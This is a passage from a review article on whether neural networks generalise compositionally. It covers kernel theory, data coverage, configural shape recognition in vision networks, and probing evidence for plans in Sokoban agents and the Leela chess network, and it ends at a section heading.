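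In Lippl and Stachenfeld's third task, six items belong to two hidden groups, and the model has to decide whether two items belong together. If it learns that A goes with B and B with C, it should infer that A goes with C. The correct answer is 1 for two items from the same group and 0 for a mixed pair, so the additivity test gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, whereas an additive task would give 0. A kernel model can learn every training pair, but for a new pair it can only add one value for each item, and no such sum can express "same group". According to the theory, the model therefore cannot generalise on this task, however many examples of the training pairs it sees. A network that changes its internal representations during training might escape this limit.

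### From SCAN to scale

The best-known early benchmark was SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. It asks a network to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Recurrent networks did well when the test commands were a random sample, but mostly failed when training had included "jump" only by itself. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported much better results with meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a Transformer on a long series of small artificial languages, so it had to work out from a few examples what the words meant and how to combine them. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, retested that model and found that it struggled with rules even slightly unlike those it had trained on, so it had evidently become systematic only within one family of rules.

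More recently, researchers have studied what kind of training data a network needs. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image networks to name two attributes of an object, such as its colour and shape, while controlling which pairs of values appeared in training. With three values for each attribute and two-thirds of the pairs in training, accuracy was near 100% on those pairs but often far lower on the others. For coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%.

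Adding up to four times as many images of the same pairs left drops of 60% to 80%. But in that experiment each value occurred in only one pair. If every red object in training is a square and every square is red, nothing in the images shows whether a label refers to colour or shape, and more of them would not help. The effect of adding new pairs is more informative:

| Share of pairs in training | Accuracy of a linear probe for the attributes | Accuracy on new pairs |
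|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | Chance |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | About 100% | Over 90% on most image sets |

In the last row, the networks' vectors were also close to additive: sums of attribute vectors explained more than 80% of their variation. The figures for new pairs are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test set to choose which stage of training to report. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) likewise found that, for image generators, the number of different combinations mattered more than the number of images of each. When trained on 75% of the colour-shape pairs, its models got both attributes right for every missing pair.

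Needing to train on three-quarters of all combinations would be a severe limitation, because each new attribute multiplies the number of combinations. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) suggests that the share needed falls as the number of possible tasks grows. Redhardt and colleagues trained plain multilayer networks on families of artificial tasks, each of which combined a few modules from a fixed set. The number of training tasks needed for good performance on new ones grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, and larger networks did better given enough data. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks' answers accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct answers on new tasks, whether the input named the modules directly, described them in words or gave only worked examples. The main findings also held when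 the networks had to learn policies for a grid world with different mixtures of rewards.

The networks still generalised poorly when a module was missing from training, when some modules appeared only with each other, or when a few were rare. The main task family was also favourable to generalisation, because it combined modules by adding their weights, which is close to the kind of combination that even kernel models can learn.

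### When a new sequence is an old function

Applying functions one after another is harder. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to apply sequences of two to six functions to strings of letters. Some models learned only from final answers, while others also learned to write out the result of each step.

In one version, each function replaced letters according to a random one-to-one table, so every sequence had a different overall effect. Models trained on final answers learned the training sequences perfectly but got 0% of new sequences right at every length. Models that wrote out the steps were almost always right. Writing out the steps turns a new sequence into a chain of familiar problems, so the model does not need a representation of the whole sequence's effect.

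With more ordinary functions, such as sorting a string or picking its most frequent letter, models trained on final answers appeared to do much better. But many sequences of these functions have the same effect. Sorting a string before or after picking its most frequent letter makes no difference, since a single letter is already sorted. A model can therefore answer correctly on a sequence it has never seen by treating it like one it has seen. The researchers grouped sequences by how often their outputs matched, then built tests in which either all or none of the new sequences shared a group with a training sequence.

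| Outputs that must match for two sequences to share a group | Accuracy, no shared groups | Accuracy, all groups shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The strict criterion in the first row shows that most of the model's success depended on overlap with familiar functions. The result with random tables supports the same conclusion without depending on any criterion. A test designer who removed only near-duplicates, as in the last row, would miss this and conclude that the model generalises well.

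Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama3-8B, a much larger pretrained model, when they trained it further to predict what programs return. Accuracy rose substantially when the training data included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and very little otherwise. They could not control how the programs differed in structure, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments with strings.

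Writing out the steps did not make the small Transformers fully systematic, since all of them did worse when functions appeared at test time in positions where those functions had been rare in training. These results may differ from those of Redhardt and colleagues because the way parts combine matters as well as coverage. A network can process modules that are added together all at once, but in a sequence it must feed the result of one function into the next.

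### Compositional codes without compositional behaviour, and the reverse

The kernel models failed on some new combinations even though the parts were cleanly separated in their input. A probe could read both attributes from the vectors of the image networks in the middle row of the earlier table, but those networks misclassified many new pairs. Redhardt and colleagues found that a good code can also be lost in a network's deeper layers. When the researchers told networks directly which modules to use, this information was no longer linearly readable in the deeper layers of the networks that failed on new tasks.

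Success does not show that a network uses a compositional code either. In the string task, a model could pass by recognising an old function under a new description. Redhardt and colleagues prove that if a network performs nearly all of a family's tasks correctly, and the tasks differ enough from each other, some decoder can recover which modules each task uses. A lookup table with an entry for every task would also satisfy the theorem, since each entry identifies its task, so being able to recover the modules does not show that the code combines parts.

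In practice, a readable code and success on new combinations often occur together. In four image generators, Redhardt and colleagues measured how well a linear probe could identify the requested items from the activations, for prompts such as "a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". Differences in the probe's accuracy accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success between kinds of prompt. This correlation may mean that the generators need a readable code to succeed, but prompts with more items could also make the items harder both to decode and to draw. Intervening on the code for a single item would help distinguish these explanations.

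## Do vision networks recognise whole shapes or collections of local parts?

A network can classify most of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, by adding up codes for the parts in view and ignoring how they are arranged. Early tests suggested that many networks did something close to this. Some newer networks are clearly sensitive to arrangement, so they are holistic in the second sense, but it is less clear whether they represent an object as a structure built from parts.

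### Classifying a bag of patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, networks that can use spatial arrangement only within small patches of an image. A BagNet computes a vector for each patch, uses a weighted sum to turn the vector into a score for every category, and averages the scores over all the patches. Because an average doesn't depend on order, rearranging the same patches would not change the answer.

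The network's top five guesses included the correct category 87.6% of the time when it used patches 33 pixels wide from images 224 pixels wide. With patches 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012.

BagNets do well because photographs contain many local clues. People tend to hold up a tench (a large fish) for the camera, so fingers in front of a greenish background are good evidence for "tench". BagNets also make characteristic mistakes, such as confusing lettering on a T-shirt with a book jacket. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a whole bicycle would.

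Ordinary vision networks can use how an image's parts are arranged, but some older ones evidently made little use of it. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images while roughly preserving their local statistics, the accuracy of VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. People find the scrambled images much harder to recognise.

The researchers also ran a version of the additivity test, covering several patches of an image one at a time and then all at once. In a BagNet, the separate effects on a category's score must add up to the joint effect if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, the effects nearly added up for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but they were less additive in deeper and more accurate networks.

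### Texture or local shape?

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested what networks do when shape and texture conflict. Their images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They measured

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture does not make a low shape bias inevitable. Repainting also removed much of what BagNets rely on. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% when trained and tested on the original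 images, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted ones. ResNet-50's accuracy fell less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

Later work has questioned this measure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network that gives the shape answer on 8% of images and the texture answer on 2% gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. A rising score may therefore mean only that a network has become worse at recognising texture. They also found that people often disagreed about the textures in the original test. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for Kim and colleagues' new set of textures.

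The original images also had the texture all over the background, so it covered a larger area than the shape. When Doshi and colleagues removed it from the background, shape bias rose substantially across a broad range of networks, although the shapes were the same. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a shift from texture towards shape in networks trained with guidance from language. The same caution applies to this result, since it also comes from images whose shape and texture conflict.

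Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information from images at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away much of the texture. It kept 83% after they cut the images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, compared with 76% for twenty human participants. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied mainly on local shape. With modern training methods, ResNet-50 kept 62% on the 6 × 6 grid, and ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%.

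This disagreement is partly about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a local shape. Both sets of results suggest that older networks relied heavily on small regions of the image. But shuffling is a poor test of whether a network is sensitive to the arrangement of parts, because it also cuts up the parts, and because a piece with a recognisable eye or wheel may be enough to identify the object. A better test needs images that cannot be identified from their pieces alone.

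### The same pieces, two animals

The visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues meet this requirement because both images in a pair consist of the same sixteen squares. The researchers made 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal, using an image generator that starts with random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text prompt.

At each step, the generator estimates the noise in the current image using the prompt for one animal, then rearranges the squares and estimates the noise using the prompt for the other. A program puts the second estimate back into the original order, combines it with the first, and uses the result to update the image. The finished picture therefore matches one prompt in the original order and the other after rearrangement.

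The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs for which a network identifies both animals:

score = pairs with both images correct / all pairs

The measure requires both answers to be correct because a classifier that used only an inventory of the squares would give the same answer to both images. It could classify half of the individual images correctly, but it would score zero on this measure. Random guessing would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%.

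Rearranging the squares creates new local patterns where their edges meet, and a network might recognise the animals from these. BagNets can test this because their patches can straddle the edges. Doshi and colleagues tested three versions, which got between one and four of the 72 pairs right, so narrow strips along the edges are not enough to recognise the animals. A network might still succeed by recognising a few neighbouring squares that form a head, without using the whole outline.

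### Which networks scored well

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. Vision Transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them, scored highest. The top scorers had learned either to match images with text or, without labels, to produce consistent descriptions of different parts of an image. The table gives four examples.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
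|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Category labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Matching images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

ViT-B/16 and SigLIP have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP identified both animals in 56 pairs and ViT-B/16 in only 17. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to configural sensitivity. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the two networks also learned from different data. The researchers obtained SigLIP's answers by comparing its image vectors with vectors for the category names, whereas ViT-B/16 has a classifier trained on ImageNet labels.

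Training without labels is not enough to produce the change from local to configural codes that Doshi and colleagues found in the best networks. They report that learning to fill in hidden parts of an image, as masked autoencoders do, does not produce it. They suggest that the training objective needs to link local views of an image to global ones. In DINOv2's training, for example, one copy of the network receives a small crop of an image and has to match the output of another copy that receives a larger view. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training otherwise identical networks with and without such an objective.

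How a network encodes position also matters. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate vector for each position in the image. Versions that encode patches' relative positions scored between 38.9% and 52.8%, although they too were trained on labels.

Shape bias and the Configural Shape Score correlated at 0.64 across the networks, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues used a corrected shape bias, which is the square root of the ordinary shape bias multiplied by the share of all trials with a shape answer. This distinguishes the two networks in Kim and colleagues' example, which get √(0.8 × 0.08) = 0.25 and √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8. Three methods raised the corrected shape bias a great deal but had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score: training on repainted images, training on images altered to fool the network, and keeping only the most active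 units in each layer. These methods evidently made networks rely less on texture without making them much better at using the arrangement of parts.

The Configural Shape Score also predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with robustness to noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Its correlation with reliance on the main object instead of the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

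The best networks came close to the human score. That score is an approximate baseline from a small laboratory experiment, in which participants saw each image for 750 milliseconds, followed by random noise, and then chose one of nine animal icons. Doshi and colleagues also repeated the network tests with 1,440 pairs, and the new scores correlated at 0.99 with the originals. The ranking therefore does not depend on the particular 72 pairs used at first, though the larger set came from the same team.

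Other comparisons with people suggest something similar. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) measured how well the patch vectors of nine networks separated an object from its surroundings. The networks that did this best also predicted human reaction times best, with a rank correlation of 0.95. DINOv3 and DINOv2 led, and networks trained on labels did worse. However, a network could group an object's patches together without representing how they are arranged.

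Networks may also contain information about shape that their classifiers do not use. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that probes could distinguish objects from backgrounds in several recent networks even when the textures were random. Some of these networks were trained on labels, and networks of this kind often did poorly on the anagrams.

### Blocking distant connections

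Doshi and colleagues studied how DINOv2 solves the anagrams by restricting its attention, the operation that passes information between patches. DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. In one condition, they let each patch receive information only from patches within one or two steps. In the other, they blocked only those neighbours. They applied each restriction to one layer at a time.

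Allowing only nearby connections sharply reduced the Configural Shape Score, especially when the restriction applied to the middle layers. Blocking nearby connections made little or no difference. The lower-scoring ViT-B/16 depended less on distant connections. When the researchers blocked distant connections in many successive layers of four DINOv2 networks, the middle layers again mattered most.

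The two conditions also differ in how many connections they remove. Away from the edges, only 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, including the patch itself. Allowing only these nearby connections removes about 95% of all connections, while blocking them removes about 5%. Some of the difference in results may therefore reflect the amount of information lost, but this can't explain all of it, because allowing only nearby connections did much less damage in early and late layers. Each square of an anagram is also about four patches wide, so this restriction cuts some connections within a square as well as those between squares.

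Measurements of image similarity fit the same account. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, which scored 77.8%, two images made of the same squares had more similar vectors than two images of the same animal made of different squares. In the late layers, images of the same animal had more similar vectors, and sharing squares made no difference. In ResNet-50, which scored 16.7%, images made of the same squares were the most similar in every layer.

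### Sensitivity to arrangement without parts

Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that their anagrams do not directly test whether networks represent objects as compositions of parts. One network might have codes for "trunk", "ear" and "leg" and bind each to a place. Another might have a conjunctive code for each outline, with one template for the entire elephant and another for the entire wolf. Both could score 100%. The squares also need not correspond to meaningful parts, since one may contain half an ear and some background.

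The images are also limited to paintings in black on a grey background, and to arrangements that the generator could make convincing. The unusual style is probably not the main reason for low scores, because even low-scoring networks could often identify one of the two images.

*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up conference abstract by the same group, examines the mechanism in more detail by separating information about position from information about content in the networks' vectors. In high-scoring networks, the layout of positions remained intact into deeper layers, while the content of each patch came to reflect its surroundings. Removing the influence of surrounding patches in the middle layers made the score collapse. This supports the earlier finding but is not an independent replication.

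A network would need to keep position separate from content to bind parts to places, but it could equally use that information to match an image against a stored outline. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could withhold some combinations of parts and places from training, then test whether the network encodes them by the same rule as the combinations it has seen.

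## Do game-playing policies plan sequences or choose move by move?

A policy produces a sequence of actions, whereas a vision network gives one answer per image. To find out whether policies use plan representations or stimulus-response chains, researchers have looked for information about later actions in the activations of networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and of one that plays chess. In both games, a seemingly harmless move can turn out several moves later to have lost the game.

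### An agent without a built-in planner

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Many programs for such games contain a hand-written planner that uses a model of the game to simulate sequences of moves and compare the results. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent built without a planner or a model of the game. It learned from rewards alone, over 250 million moves.

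The agent is a recurrent network with three layers. It runs all three layers three times before each action, and each run is called a tick. Its activations carry over between ticks and between actions. Each layer has a grid the same size as the board, with 32 numbers for each square.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they gave every square two labels. One is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, and the other is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after the level ended.

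They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the activations. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations at the square being labeled and had 160 adjustable values, 32 for each of the five labels. On 1,000 new levels, these probes did far better than similar probes that received the board itself. Adding the activations of the surrounding squares helped only a little, so the network evidently stores information about each square's future in that square's activations. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The predictions often contained mistakes, mostly about where the agent would walk when it wasn't pushing a box.

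A test with extra thinking time makes it less likely that probes predict later actions only because the agent follows a stimulus-response chain. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved from tick to tick, even though the board stayed the same and provided no new stimulus. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that extra time also improves play, with this type of agent's solve rate rising by 4.7% when it receives the first observation ten times before acting.

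Bush and colleagues also compared 50 snapshots of the agent from early in training and found that those with more readable plans gained more from extra time. This is weaker evidence, because many abilities improve together during training, so two abilities would correlate even if neither depended on the other.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent uses these codes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent to walk or for it to push a box along. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers edited its activations by adding the probe's vector for "never" on squares along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added vectors of similar length from untrained probes.

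| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five probes and covers 200 levels, which the researchers made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. The untrained probes' results for the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points, but the trained probes' results varied little.

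These results show that the codes influence the route, but they are less direct evidence that the agent follows a stored plan, because the researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step. An agent that only checked the codes on neighbouring squares at each fork might respond in the same way. A stricter test would change a later action without changing the current one. However, in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows decoded after the edit follow the long route even though the researchers edited only its first square, so the network must have computed the rest of the path itself.

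The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes from individual levels. In one, the arrows first took a box along the shortest route to a target, down a corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor, leaving the agent unable to get behind it. Over the next ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the researchers added walls partway through, and the agent formed a new path around them, much as Tolman and Honzik's rats switched routes when they found one blocked. The researchers designed these levels to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the agent corrects itself.

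### Paths that grow from both ends

Taufeeque and colleagues examined another trained copy of this type of agent and found that they could read its plans without probes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel assigns one number to every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels, which store the future movements of boxes or of the agent. A high value on a square in a "push right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

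To check this classification, they erased what a group of channels had kept from earlier steps, but let the network recompute what it could from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

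Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a different next action. Edits to the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For channels that store the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. These channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test did not account for this. The researchers suspect that the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect it.

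Each direction has its own channels, so the researchers could see how paths form by examining the weights between the channels. These weights are arranged in kernels, small grids of multipliers that the network applies in the same way at every square. One kind of kernel extends a path forwards. If "push right" is active on a square, the kernel activates "push right" on the next square to the right, where the box would end up. Another kind extends paths backwards from a target, and others make a path turn a corner. The kernels therefore contain the part of the game's rules that determines where each push leaves a box.

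A small invented board shows how these pieces work together. The columns are A to D and the rows 1 to 4.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | player | | | |
| **2** | | box | | wall |
| **3** | | | wall | |
| **4** | | | | target |

1. The network's first kernels respond to the objects on the board. They activate "down" and "right" at B2, where the box is, and "right" at C4, because a push to the right from there would put a box on the target.
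2. The forward kernels extend both paths from the box, activating "down" at B3 and "right" at C2. The backward kernel extends the path from the target, activating "right" at B4.
3. A push down from B3 would leave the box on B4, where "right" is already active. The path from the box and the path from the target have met.
4. A push right from C2 would run into the wall at D2, so the "right" channel has a negative value there. The backward kernel carries that value to C2 and then to B2, which weakens the path to the right.
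5. "Down" and "right" are both active at B2, and each inhibits the other. "Down" is now stronger, so it suppresses "right".

The remaining arrows are "down" at B2 and B3, then "right" at B4 and C4. The player can follow them by pushing from above and then walking round to push from the left. This description leaves out paths that start in other directions. In the real network, several channels represent each direction, their values change gradually, and the steps overlap.

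Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning step on a 20 × 20 board, where a path growing back from the target ran into a wall and then retreated to an earlier junction. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the path and planned to push the box straight through the wall. They repeated the edit on 512 levels in cases where a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. It prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in channels for distant moves, but only 48.9% in channels for imminent ones, where negative values also have other uses. They also tested the competition between directions by removing the connections between "down" and "right" on a board with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

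### A plan made of local links

Each arrow in this plan looks like a stimulus-response association, such as "if a box is on B3, push it down." The path is a series of these links, each producing the situation in which the next applies. But the network computes the links for the particular board, whereas in a pure chain they would be fixed before the agent encountered the level. The network keeps a link only if the path it belongs to can continue, so a wall two squares away can change the push the agent makes now. The network therefore represents a plan, but it assembles the plan from small links instead of storing the route as a unit.

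The plan is also compositional, since the same kernels build every path. Some of this reuse is built into the architecture, which applies each kernel identically at every square. The kernels can work on boards much larger than the 10 × 10 boards used in training, but only with adjusted weights. Without the adjustment, path activations faded after 10 to 15 squares and the agent failed. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let paths grow further, and the agent then solved one level enlarged to 40 × 40. A larger increase made the plans unstable.

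One arrow per square cannot represent a plan in which boxes cross the same square twice in different directions. This is Lashley's problem with the sequence A-B-C-D-B-E. The network handles it by using one set of channels for roughly the next ten steps and another for about ten to fifty steps ahead. Until the agent makes the earlier push, the code for that push keeps the later one out of the short-term channels. This inhibition then ends, and the later push moves from the long-term channels to the short-term ones.

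The agent usually takes the shortest route because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, not because it compares lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues filled its memory with two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer path, which reached the target with higher activation. When the long path had three squares to go and the short one had two, the agent chose the short one. This heuristic inside the planning process gives the wrong answer when an experimenter gives the longer path a head start.

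The researchers go further and describe the agent as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They compare the path values to a learned estimate of each push's value, because targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it. They acknowledge that the resemblance is partial. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the path values include no penalty for length. Their account also does not explain how the agent decides to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can change which plan wins.

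Four more copies of the network, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels, path-extending kernels and inhibition between directions, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. It could still depend on the architecture, whose grid matches the board. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

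### Future moves inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program, which explores many continuations before each move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that suggests moves, without the search. This 15-layer Transformer is still rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. Because the version they analysed receives only the current position, it cannot carry a plan from one move to the next, as the Sokoban agent can. Any look-ahead therefore has to happen within a single pass through the layers.

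The network has a vector for each of the 64 squares, and the 24 attention heads in every layer pass information between these vectors. Researchers can therefore test whether the square where a piece will land later affects the choice of move now.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that have one winning move and a known best line of play. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough, and those that Leela itself got wrong, since it might not represent the best line. About 22,500 (2.5%) remained. In their main example, a player sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and the player gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The selection favoured such sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, and the evidence for look-ahead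 was weaker in the other 17%.

Chess papers count moves in different ways. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the knight's move is the first, the pawn's capture the second and the rook's move the third. The important question is whether the rook's landing square affects the network's choice of the knight's move.

Their first experiment copied activations from one position into another. For each puzzle they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the vector for one square with the vector from the altered position. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, which for a move with probability *p* are

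log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

In layer 10, replacing the vector for the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the vector for the most influential of the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced them by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

The second line of evidence concerns how this information reaches the first move. One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the network must also have other ways to use the information. The researchers also identified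 heads whose connections follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads that match the piece moved there. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. These heads seem to help the network work out what the piece could do from its new square.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move from the activations, given the landing square of the first. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The 92% figure applies to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line, not to chess positions in general.

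The experiments with replaced vectors and blocked connections show that information tied to a future move's square causally affects the present choice, so by this report's definition Leela has a plan representation in these positions. The representation of the rook's move helps select the knight's move, but the network does not keep the plan to carry it out later. After the opponent replies, it computes its next move from the beginning, using the new position.

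### How far ahead, and along how many lines?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The count includes both sides' moves and starts with the present one, so the seventh move is the player's fourth, although the result is often summarised as looking seven moves ahead. The evidence is weaker for later moves. Probes for the seventh move had low accuracy, though still higher than for a random network.

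The mechanism also depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The head that links the third move to the first mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. It mattered less for other patterns, and for some, no single head had much effect. It also had a larger role in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in the others. In longer puzzles, the first head also seemed to pass information back from the fifth move when the preceding moves formed the pattern it responds to, which is some evidence that Leela reuses these parts. If so, the head responds to a relation between moves rather than a fixed number of moves ahead.

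Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz examined 609 puzzles in which the network chose each of two good lines about half the time. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if later moves on both lines affect the decision, but it falls well short of showing a general search through possible moves.

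The opponent's replies had no clear direct effect when they landed on squares not shared with other moves, although probes suggested that the network represents them. This is hard to fit with full look-ahead, because chess players need to consider replies, since a sacrifice works only if the opponent has no good answer. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles. Alternatively, Leela may recognise tactical patterns that involve the squares of its own future moves, without working through the moves one by one. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The experiments are stronger evidence that future moves matter than that the network simulates the game.

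### Solutions found and then lost

These studies used puzzles that Leela solved. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for puzzles where the network found the solution partway through its computation but then gave a different answer. They took the activations after each layer, skipped all later layers, and used the network's final stage to turn the activations into a choice of move. This technique, known as the logit lens, produces a chess player for each layer.

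These players generally improved with depth. On the Elo scale, where higher means stronger, choosing a move from the input alone gave a rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 by layer 5, changed little until layer 10, and then climbed to 2268 for the full network. But the network solved some puzzles at an intermediate layer and got them wrong at the end. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles.

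Using much the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required Leela to find the rest of the solution when given the correct moves up to that point. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network's final choice was a quiet move, neither a capture nor a check. Almost half of the solutions ended in checkmate.

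Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments to test whether the look-ahead had failed in these positions, and found that it still worked, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one puzzle with a checkmate in two, cutting the connection reduced the final probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

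Look-ahead may not have found every forgotten solution. The correct move was a check in 76.9% of these puzzles and a capture in 77.9% (many were both), and the intermediate layers tend to favour forcing moves, so a crude preference for checks would sometimes give the right answer by luck. Against this, 63.4% of the solutions were still the top choice after the last attention step, just before the network's final calculation on each square. The researchers also cut the layer 12 connection in puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and had the correct move on top in the second-to-last layer, and the correct move lost its top place in 29.9% of them. Look-ahead through that connection was therefore necessary for some of the intermediate solutions, while the others may have depended on different connections or on heuristics.

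### Look-ahead against safe play

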